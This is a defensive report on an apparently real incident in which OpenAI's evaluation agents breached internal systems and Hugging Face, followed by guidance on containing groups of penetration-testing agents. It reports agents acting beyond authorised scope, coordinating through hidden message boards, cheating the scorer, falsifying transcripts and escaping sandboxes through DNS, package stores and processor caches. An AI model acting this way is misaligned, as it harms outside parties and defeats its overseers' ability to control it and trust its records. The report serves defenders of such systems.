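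On the evening of 9 July, several agents tested a technique for altering transcripts on themselves, and seven agents stopped within five minutes, the most in any five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. One agent warned the others to end the experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that the experiment was the cause. If it was, the technique disabled several agents before any of them could pass on the result, whereas an agent working alone would have disabled only itself.

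Agents also got in each other's way at Hugging Face. One complained that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. The agents had invented rules to prevent this, such as announcing a plan and waiting for objections, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead with a risky proposal.

The board had no way to check who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then started adding digital signatures, which let a reader confirm that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures. But a signature doesn't make an instruction safe or authorised, and at least one agent ran a script without checking the signature.

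The group sometimes held an agent back. One agent had found a way to send email and wanted to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first. Another agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

### Why so many agents joined in

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agree that impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

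That ratio doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. Agents that can't solve their task keep going, so they have more time to come across the board than agents that solve theirs and stop. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join when it let them reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason far longer than its public products allow. It had also trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent.

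ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible targets higher, at 30% to 40%. The gap may be due to OpenAI's scorer, which would have accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent obtained it. Some tasks that looked solved may therefore have been impossible too.

OpenAI believes stuck agents thought of leaving each other notes because they had learned to do so in training. Difficulty and persistence don't explain where the idea came from. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to runs without the tool. The prototype had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed.

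OpenAI found that training had rewarded other bad behaviour. For example, an agent that had to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. During one of the training runs behind the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

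This explanation fits how quickly the agents rebuilt the board, two days after OpenAI erased it. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The trends also don't prove that the rewards caused what happened in July. Besides the prototype, the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for about 5% of the agents. That share doesn't show that Sol was less inclined to join, because it also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

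The accounts differ most on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour of 11 July. The model could tag several reasons for each agent.

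| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring to see what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

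About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution or show how the scorer had treated it. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore smaller than it first appears, since agents with either motive were trying to pass the evaluation by cheating.

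The tags are less reliable than they look in the table. There was far too much text for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, to tag it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they had no time to check the tags in detail. The counts for respectable motives, such as helping peers, may therefore be too high.

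The agents went beyond what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI had told them to hack, but its instructions limited them to a particular vulnerability in a particular target, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. It is hard for outsiders to judge how clear those limits were because, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt.

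An agent working alone might also have ignored the limit, as several did in the other evaluations of 2026. Working in a group gave the agents more reasons to continue. One agent accepted that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt other agents' goals as a separate cause.

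In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a person, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't part of their task or saw no way to do it. Others reported to the message board instead.

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and misleading messages from peers. The full combination may well be rare, but the agents built at least three message boards between May and July, so their means of working together was not a one-off.

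### How a commercial test differs

In a commercial test, the operator usually wants its agents to cooperate and gives them a channel for communicating. The agents don't have to find each other, as OpenAI's did, but the operator also knows where their messages are. It can read them, limit what each agent may write and trace every entry to the agent that wrote it.

Black Lantern Security, a security company, has built an experimental tool called red-run that works roughly this way. It uses a team of agents to solve capture-the-flag challenges. Each agent has its own window, where a person sees and approves every action and can redirect the agent or stop it with one key. One agent only maintains the shared record, removing duplicates and tracking where each finding came from. But the agents can also message each other directly, so the operator has to watch those messages as well as the record.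 The design also assumes a team small enough for one person to follow.

Commercial agents are more likely to have their safeguards on. For ExploitGym, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers and was using lighter instructions than in its products. In preliminary tests after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked.

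These are OpenAI's results on its own products, and a penetration tester may have to turn off some of the same safeguards. The benefit also depends on the size of the group. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of breaking into an outside system, and better instructions reduce this to 0.01%. With 50 agents that act independently, the chance that at least one breaks in falls from about 40% to 0.5%. With 10,000 agents, it is still about 63% even with the better instructions. If the agents share their discoveries, one break-in may let the others in too.

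Most commercial tests will use closer to 50 agents than 10,000 and will run for days at most. A client can also accept that there was no way in, which was not an acceptable result in ExploitGym. But an operator could still recreate the pressure of an impossible task by telling 50 agents to keep trying until one succeeds.

The breach is most relevant to operators that test several clients at once. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and containers, much as agents testing the dental clinics and agents testing a bank would. OpenAI's agents found each other through an ordinary service that the company had provided for installing programs. If the operator's two teams install programs from the same package store, the agents testing the bank could find a note about the clinics' database, or the password to it. The same could happen through a shared cache, a log server or anything else that agents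 on one job can write to and agents on another can read.

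## How can a group of agents be contained?

An operator can't count on its agents to ignore another client's password in a shared store, or to recognise a decoy file. Pasquini and colleagues therefore assume that a determined attacker will eventually run any code they like in the worker, and their design focuses on what the attacker could reach from there. If the worker holds nothing valuable and gives no access to other systems, the operator can delete it and start again.

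### Telling a model its limits and enforcing them

An operator can instruct the model to test only the booking site, or it can enforce that limit by setting up the network so that the worker's traffic can't reach anything else. The instruction affects what an agent is likely to try, but only enforcement can block an attempt to reach another system.

Instructions are worth including, since one added sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks by about 84%. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on ExploitGym, the instructions and software of a public product could cut a model's tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. But OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It also changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

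Even a well-established 100-fold reduction wouldn't be a boundary. The rate is an average over the situations OpenAI tested, but an attacker who plants a decoy chooses the situation and can keep changing it until the decoy works. The rate also describes the model's choices, so it doesn't apply once an intruder types commands directly into the worker. A network rule that blocks the payment service applies to all traffic, regardless of who sends it or why. The rule can still fail because of a software flaw or an incorrect setting, but the operator can look for these in advance and fix each one for every agent at once.

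Sandbox controls differ in how strongly they are enforced. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale that rates the parts of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A control with no enforcement scores 0. A control scores 1 if a program in the sandbox can ignore it, such as a setting for how programs should send their traffic. It scores 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces it irreversibly. Structural limits, presumably including the lack of a network connection, score 4. The guardrails in the tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited check only the model's own requests, so they would score about 1 against an intruder in the worker.

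Pasquini and colleagues want limits that neither the model nor the worker can change, so that any change needs the user's approval. They see little security benefit in banning particular commands inside the worker, such as those that delete files, because the worker is disposable. The most important limits are on what leaves the worker.

### Separating the parts

To test the dental clinics this way, the operator first separates the orchestrator from the worker. The orchestrator has to hold the model provider's key and the records of the test, so it runs in its own container or on its own machine, on a separate part of the network. The worker holds no secrets. If one of the worker's tools needs a key, the orchestrator or a credential broker makes the tool's call for it.

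Only two channels connect the orchestrator and the worker. One carries commands to the worker and returns their output, and the other carries files. Pasquini and colleagues advise against a shared folder because an intruder could use the ones in RedAmon and PentestGPT to alter those programs' own code. They also want the orchestrator to run as few tools as possible. One AIRecon tool ran Python code on the orchestrator, which was on the operator's own machine. Even a tool that only saves reports can be dangerous if an agent chooses the file name, because a crafted name might overwrite one of the orchestrator's files.

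Each client gets its own workers, which the operator destroys after the test. Containers may not separate these workers well enough, because all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and a kernel flaw could let an intruder escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder must also defeat the software that separates it from the physical machine. This barrier is most useful when workers run files from the target, need unusual privileges or share hardware with another client's test. One practical arrangement is a virtual machine for each client, with a container inside it for each agent.

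Each worker also needs its own identity for every service it uses. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents read each other's notes and later helped them become administrators. With separate identities, a service can limit each worker to its own files, and the operator can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Permissions should expire when the task ends. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI has since reduced its standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps even when it isn't using them.

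### Treating the worker's output as hostile

The orchestrator still has to read the worker's output, and an intruder who controls the worker can put anything in it. If the orchestrator's code carelessly passes this output to a command line or database, part of it may run as a command. The orchestrator should therefore treat everything from the worker as plain data.

A tool's output can also mislead the model about where text came from. Pasquini and colleagues found that Strix used text markers to show where a tool's result began and ended. A hostile result could include the closing marker, making the text after it seem to come from the user. Model providers offer a structured format for tool results that doesn't rely on such markers.

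Malicious code can also escape containment through human testers. A worker might produce a sample attack for the client's report that contains hidden malicious code, which runs when a tester opens the file on a laptop. In the proposed design, files can leave the worker only through a narrow tool that copies them to an isolated folder, where software can inspect them or a person can approve them. The tester should then open them in another disposable environment.

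The worker's output spreads within the group through the shared notebook. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SEAgent that could limit this. The operator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes. Software then tracks how information moves between them and blocks an action, or asks the user, if the path breaks a rule. One rule could prevent anything in the patient database from reaching an agent that posts in public, however many other agents handle it on the way. This would have stopped the leak through the three agents described earlier.

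SEAgent blocked every attack in its benchmarks. But Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them. The incidents of 2026 contradict the second assumption, although a rule about where patient data may go would apply whatever the agent's reason for moving it. A single label for a penetration tester's command line also isn't very informative, because the tool can do almost anything.

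No such rule can distinguish a true note from a false one. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automated check that can reliably replace human review of what agents write to memory, and agents write too often for a person to approve every entry.

### What each control changed in Red Hat's tests

Red Hat's *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026) measured some of these controls by adding them one at a time. Its author, Roy Belio, attacked OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with 91 hostile prompts at each of three levels of protection. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all the prompts, so he used an open model whose ability to refuse had been removed, which meant that only the surrounding system could stop an attack.

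At the first level, the agent's commands ran in an environment that contained 22 sensitive settings, including passwords and keys. At the second, they ran in a separate container without those secrets and with almost no network access. The third level added a classifier that screened prompts for injected instructions. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

| Attack | No controls | Separate container and network rules | Classifier added |
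|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the cluster of machines | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions in encoded text | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting false memories or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Moving the commands away from the secrets ended credential theft, and the network rules ended attacks on the cluster. The classifier stopped the encoded instructions, but it let through a plain request to read a system file and send it to an outside server. It looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions, and this request had none. Nothing reliably stopped agents from saving false memories, because saving memories is part of their job.

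The figures are rough because the 91 prompts were spread over 15 types of attack, or about six each, so a rise from 17% to 33% may be a single extra success. Even an attack that works 39% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing six times in a row. The 38% for sandbox escapes probably overstates real escapes, since Belio also tried eight ways of gaining administrator rights in the new container and all failed.

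They failed partly by luck. The container had every privilege Linux offers, because the remote-login program needed some of them, but that program happened to run the agent's commands as an ordinary user. Red Hat warns against relying on this. Whether a worker's programs ran as administrator was decisive in this container. Pasquini and colleagues hold that it hardly matters, which may be true in a container with few privileges.

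### From a written scope to network rules

In Pasquini and colleagues' design, the main limit on a worker is an egress proxy, a program outside the worker that all its traffic must pass through. The orchestrator stores the list of permitted destinations, so an intruder in the worker can't edit it. For the dental clinics, the operator could translate the rules of engagement as follows.

| Written scope | Enforcement outside the worker |
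|---|---|
| Test the booking site and the staff portal | Allow connections to those names, at addresses the clinics have confirmed |
| Test only on weeknights | Open the rules at the agreed hour, then close them and cut any live connections |
| Test the patient database | Block the workers and let the broker make each approved login |
| Leave the payment service alone | Block it by name and address, in case someone later writes a broader rule |
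| Don't change any records | Use read-only accounts and approval gates, because network rules can't enforce this |
| Anything not listed | Block it and record the attempt |

Before the test, the operator checks that the clinics control these systems, for instance by asking them to publish a code on each site. If the agents later find another machine that seems to belong to the clinics, a person has to confirm that it does and add it to the list.

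In *AI Pentesting*, a set of minimum requirements from the security vendor Aikido, Shah argues that agents will eventually stray, so software must check every outgoing request. Aikido's agents, when told to test a staging site (a private copy for trying out changes), sometimes followed links to the live site. A network rule stops such a request before it leaves the operator's system; otherwise, the clinics' patients could be the first to notice that an agent has reached the live site.

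The proxy can usually see which site an encrypted connection is for, but not which page the agent requests or what it sends. To allow some pages and block others, the proxy must decrypt the traffic. Because it then handles patient data too, it needs the same protection as the evidence store.

### Redirects, shared addresses and calls back

A website can answer a request by redirecting the visitor to another address, and most programs follow the redirect automatically. If the booking site redirects an agent to the payment service, the proxy should treat the redirect as a new request and refuse it. The agent can still report where the redirect pointed.

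Small businesses' websites often share a server with other customers' sites, so a rule that allows the server's address may also allow attacks on those sites. The proxy should therefore check the site's name as well as its address. In an encrypted connection, the site name sent outside the encryption can differ from the one in the request inside it, so the proxy may have to decrypt traffic to a shared server to confirm which site it is for. The operator needs the hosting firm's permission for port scans, which have no site name to check, and for heavy traffic, which can slow down every site on the server.

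Cloud services also change their customers' IP addresses, so if the booking site moves during the test, its old address may pass to another company. The proxy should look up the site's domain name itself for each new connection and check that the address it gets is within the ranges the clinics confirmed. This check also protects the operator, because whoever controls the clinics' domain could point the name at a machine on the operator's own network.

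The staff portal may use another company's login service. The agents need to sign in, but the clinics can't give permission to attack that company. A broker can complete the login outside the worker and attach the resulting session to permitted requests, so the worker never needs to contact the login service.

Some flaws don't show in the target's reply. To prove one, a tester gets the target to contact a machine the tester controls. The operator can run a small listener for this, separate from the worker and the orchestrator, that records only the source address and time of each connection. The listener shouldn't have a route into the operator's network, because a hostile target can send it anything. If a connection comes from an address that isn't the clinics', another company may be processing their data, and the agents should stop that line of testing until a person has found out whose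 address it is.

### Indirect routes

Blocking a worker's direct internet access isn't enough if it can get online through another connected system, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that a worker that takes over a permitted service can reach everything that service can. Operators tend to ask what data could leave through each permitted service but forget to ask what the service itself can reach.

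GitLab recommends blocking package store functions that workers never need, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens. The store should be able to contact only the public registries it copies from. Its normal traffic varies little, so operators can set alerts for anything unusual. If an untrusted worker can reach an internal service, operators should protect that service as if it were on the public internet.

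A penetration-testing operator can go further and copy the tools it needs into each worker before the test begins. A read-only copy for each client removes the route out and the place where agents on different jobs could leave notes for each other. The same applies to caches. In May, OpenAI's agents used a web cache and users' publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up their own relay program on Hugging Face, then sent a Google search through it. In July, they recovered data from pictures that an outside screenshot service had made for them.

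Data can leave a sandbox through queries to DNS, the system that turns site names into addresses. In Red Hat's test, the sandbox could still send queries to any DNS server, and Belio used them to smuggle out a file. His first fix, a rule naming the approved server's address, matched nothing because the cluster replaces that address with another before it checks the rule. A second rule, which identified the server by its label, worked.

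But an approved DNS server may forward queries to the internet. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that had to identify the author of a blog post couldn't do so with its search tool. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agent found that its DNS server forwarded queries to the internet and used this to question a public chatbot. Red Hat's second rule probably wouldn't have stopped this. OpenAI has since limited queries to approved names and types, with blocks at two independent layers.

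The target itself is the hardest indirect route to close in a penetration test. Agents are supposed to take over systems on the permitted list, and those systems have their own connections. If an agent takes over the booking site's server, it can contact the payment service from there, and the only traffic through the operator's proxy will be to the booking site. The operator can require approval before any agent runs commands on a target, but only the clinics can restrict what their server can connect to. They could do this for the nights of the test, or provide a copy of the site on a closed network.

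### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose the operator has a sandbox, an egress proxy and an outer firewall, and each fails in 1 test in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together in 1 test in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose every worker can also reach a package store with its own internet connection, and agents take over the store in 1 test in 200. In those tests, they can get out without defeating any of the three controls.

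The real risk is therefore about 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times the risk estimated from the three controls. Making each control ten times as reliable would barely change this, whereas making the store ten times as hard to take over would reduce the risk to about 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but the order of events at OpenAI was similar. OpenAI says that on 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, so it went through Artifactory.

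Controls can also fail together when they share something, such as an administrator's account or a template with a wrong address. Agents that share discoveries make this worse, because all of them can use a flaw that one finds by chance. An operator can test whether controls are independent by switching them off one at a time in a closed copy of the system and checking that the others still block the traffic.

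The egress proxy can be a shared weakness too, since it reads data from hostile sites. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could use malicious data to exploit the flaw and run code on systems that use Envoy, which many companies use as a proxy. An outer firewall that lets the proxy contact only the clinics' systems would limit the damage, as long as an intruder in the proxy can't change the firewall's rules.

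### How OpenAI rebuilt its isolation

After the July breach, OpenAI redesigned its research systems on the assumption that any workload, service or machine might be compromised. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Technical controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits. OpenAI also isolated, restricted or replaced the shared services that workers could still reach.

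The September escape through DNS happened while this work was under way. OpenAI paused its frontier training again and had teams of its strongest agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, giving them the code and the settings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes one method of communication, in which agents altered data in a processor's cache and measured how long it took to load. Two clients' agents might be able to communicate this way if they share a physical processor, even in separate virtual machines, so a client with very sensitive data may need its own hardware.

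OpenAI had kept some outside connections for measuring, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that "almost every one of these services" had vulnerabilities that gave the agents limited internet access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying there was no route, because it relies on the monitors to notice an attempt.

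OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October. Its models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages and can't reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, says the July breach showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

The head of Coder calls the July escape a red herring in TechRadar, arguing that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. The shared credentials and the badly isolated package store support his argument. But OpenAI's agents also escaped from virtual machines that the company had deliberately hardened, so good configuration doesn't solve the whole problem.

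A penetration-testing operator can copy most of this design, but it can't run the test entirely offline if the client wants its live systems tested. It can still keep the agents' tools and reference material offline and allow only the connection to the target.

### What the designs have not been shown to withstand

No published test shows any of these designs containing a large group of the strongest agents while they attack a live, hostile target. Pasquini and colleagues derived their architecture from the failures of existing tools but report no attack on a working version of it. Red Hat tested one agent at a time, with a model chosen for its willingness rather than its skill.

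OpenAI's exercise was much tougher, but the environment it tested had no live internet access, and OpenAI ran the exercise and reported the results itself. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research haven't verified the fixes.

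The designs also do little to protect the client's own systems. If the clinics' booking site is on the permitted list, the proxy will pass both a request to read the opening hours and a request to delete every appointment.

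## Who watches the agents, and who can stop them?

Network rules do little to protect the systems in scope, so the operator also needs a record of what the agents do and a way to hold back dangerous actions. If both fail, the operator has to be able to stop the whole group at once.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose a receptionist finds on Thursday morning that 30 appointments are missing, and the clinics ask the operator whether its agents deleted them. The operator has to find every request that touched an appointment overnight and establish when it was sent, by which agent and from which account, which system received it, and what happened. Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails*, a vendor's description of its own product, argues that this answer should be available immediately, not days later in a report.

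The account name is the detail in a log most likely to be useless. If 20 agents share one login, the log shows only that the test account deleted the appointments, not which agent did it. A broker that issues a separate handle to each agent solves this, because its own log ties each login to one agent. The log should also link each action to the task behind it, any notebook entry the agent relied on and the person who approved it. An investigator can then trace a bad decision back to its source, such as a hostile error page that another agent read hours earlier.

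The log should include failed actions too, because a log of successes alone would leave out most of the warning signs. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face breach failed. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), the agents learned from these failures which services and permissions they could use, and changed their methods until they had a working route.

The log should store each system's raw reply as well as the agent's reasoning, because an agent that misreads a reply will also misreport it.

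### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

Wijk and colleagues examined OpenAI transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the records of tool calls, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. I can't fully reconcile these accounts, but they may refer to different records. A log can accurately record the command that an agent requested while the worker runs something else.

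The operator should record each action in several places. The orchestrator can log what the model requested, the worker's host machine can log which programs ran, and the egress proxy can log outbound traffic. If the three logs don't match, someone should find out why.

All of these records should go to a separate log server through an account that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. A hijacked worker could still send false entries, but it couldn't remove the true ones. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. The people and programs that run the test shouldn't administer the server, and its passwords should be kept out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool.

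Hugging Face said it rebuilt the attack from logs that survived on a code sandbox the agents had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The figure of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions that the company could recover.

### Why people can't approve everything

Requiring approval for every action can work with a few agents, as in Black Lantern Security's experimental tool, but it wouldn't have worked in the Hugging Face breach. At 30 seconds per action, one reviewer would have needed about 147 hours to check all 17,600 actions, but the recorded activity lasted only about 108. The actions were also unevenly spread. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for Saturday 11 July alone. Reviewing those would have taken 64 hours, enough to keep eight people busy for eight hours each without a break.

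Thirty seconds is also too little time to judge a difficult request. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take 52 hours to review at thirty seconds each. But the investigators did the grouping afterwards, when they could see which actions belonged together.

A tired reviewer will probably approve requests without reading them, so approval gates are most useful when they are rare. Of the 12 free tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited, only RedAmon lists one, and it is optional.

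### Which actions need approval

Terra Security divides its agents' actions into those they may take alone, those that need a person's approval and those it forbids. Agents can run reconnaissance and non-destructive tests without approval, but a human tester must approve database writes and anything that might interrupt a live service. The company says this leaves people to handle the risky decisions while agents do the repetitive 95% of testing, but it gives no evidence for that figure.

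An operator can divide actions in a similar way by asking whether each one can be undone, how certain it is that the target is in scope, and what data the action touches. The table applies these questions to the dental clinics.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Is the target in scope? | Data touched | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the booking site's public pages at the agreed rate | Nothing to undo | Yes | None private | Allow |
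| Log in as an invented patient and view an appointment | Nothing to undo | Yes | Invented | Allow |
| Log in to the patient database with a discovered password | The data stays unchanged | Yes | Real patients' records | Ask |
| Run a command on the booking site's server | Usually | Yes, but the server may connect to other systems | Unknown | Ask |
| Test a newly found machine that carries the clinics' name | Unknown | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Ask, and confirm the owner first |
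| Copy the whole patient table | No | Yes | Real patients' records | Forbid |
| Delete an appointment | Not reliably | Yes | Real patients' records | Forbid |
| Use a discovered key for the payment service | No | No | Payment records | Forbid |

The worst answer in a row should decide whether an action is allowed, because an action can be safe in one respect and terrible in another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. A gate that checked only for destruction could therefore have allowed those requests, along with the theft of credentials and private data.

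Software outside the model should classify each action by the actual request, address and account, because an agent may call a request harmless when it is mistaken or has been hijacked. Fixed rules also misclassify some actions. For example, a link that seems to open an appointment may cancel it, so the operator still needs read-only accounts and the clinics still need backups. Some limits have to apply to the whole group of agents, since 10,000 permitted requests, each for one patient's record, would copy the whole table.

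The reviewer should see the exact request as well as the agent's explanation, and each approval should allow one action to run once. If nobody answers in time, the software should refuse the request. In AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra often treated an automatic reply as permission, so an unattended approval step that sends such replies can be worse than having none.

A second model can shorten the queue. OpenAI recommends a mode for its coding agent in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. This is a useful filter, but Wijk and colleagues found that a model reviewing the breach often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The second model should therefore not be able to authorize forbidden actions.

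### What OpenAI did about its alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table gives the record from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no action |
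| 27 June | An alert showed a port sweep, a search for open services across many machines | They traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed Artifactory's outage, and staff found an unauthorised user and plugins | They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | They restarted the cyber evaluations |
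| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert showed unusual use of Artifactory's identities | They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Files the agents had saved contained Hugging Face credentials | They contacted Hugging Face and finished blocking new ExploitGym runs |

The decision on 27 June is the most troubling, because the monitoring worked. It raised the alarm two weeks before agents ran code at Hugging Face, and the responders correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. But they apparently had no rule requiring them to end the run after such a discovery.

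OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after finding that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood what the message board meant, although on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the company's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

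On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the first run was stopped, an agent solved a challenge in the intended way.

Hugging Face was also slow to react. Tech Wire Asia reports that its systems connected several warning signs but rated the incident too low to alert the on-call team. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone noticing. An operator can treat a burst of blocked requests at its own proxy as an alarm, because the blocks show that an agent keeps trying to leave, even though the control is working.

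METR and Redwood didn't review OpenAI's response, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI itself.

### How AISI halted its tests

AISI stopped its agents much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI says the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code the agent had submitted to a public project. The institute ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

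AISI stopped everything related to the evaluation before it knew how far the problem went, whereas OpenAI's responders in June investigated and let the run continue. AISI also had an easier job, because it had 122 runs in total, compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in July, and its agents hadn't attacked AISI's own systems.

AISI did not notice the agents' unsanctioned activity until three days after it began on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the activity might have gone on longer if it had chosen a less conspicuous route. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

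### An emergency stop for the whole group

Stopping one agent does little if others have its notes and passwords. An emergency stop for a group should begin with revoking credentials, because a stolen credential may work from machines that the operator doesn't control. In the clinics' test, the broker cancels every handle, and the clinics disable the test accounts and change any password the agents have found.

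The operator then cuts network access at the proxy and the outer firewall, including connections already open. Next, it halts the workers, the orchestrator and any software that restarts them. At Hugging Face, the agents had set up programs on 11 machines that could recreate one another, so deleting them one at a time would have failed. Freezing the workers is better than deleting them immediately, because their memory and disks may contain evidence.

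One control should trigger all of this, and it should work from outside any machine the agents might have taken over. A message asking the agents to stop isn't enough. Both the operator and the clinics' named engineer should be able to use the control, and software should trigger it automatically if, for instance, an agent gets into an excluded system. I would also require more authority to restart a test than to stop one, given how quickly OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July.

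The last step is to search for what the agents left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Removing the accounts wasn't enough, because the agents had also stolen the signing key that Artifactory used to recognise administrators, which let them create new valid credentials at any time. Earlier in July they had obtained access tokens that lasted a year, but without administrator rights.

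OpenAI therefore rebuilt the whole compromised cluster and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. Even so, it is hard to be sure a search has found everything. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

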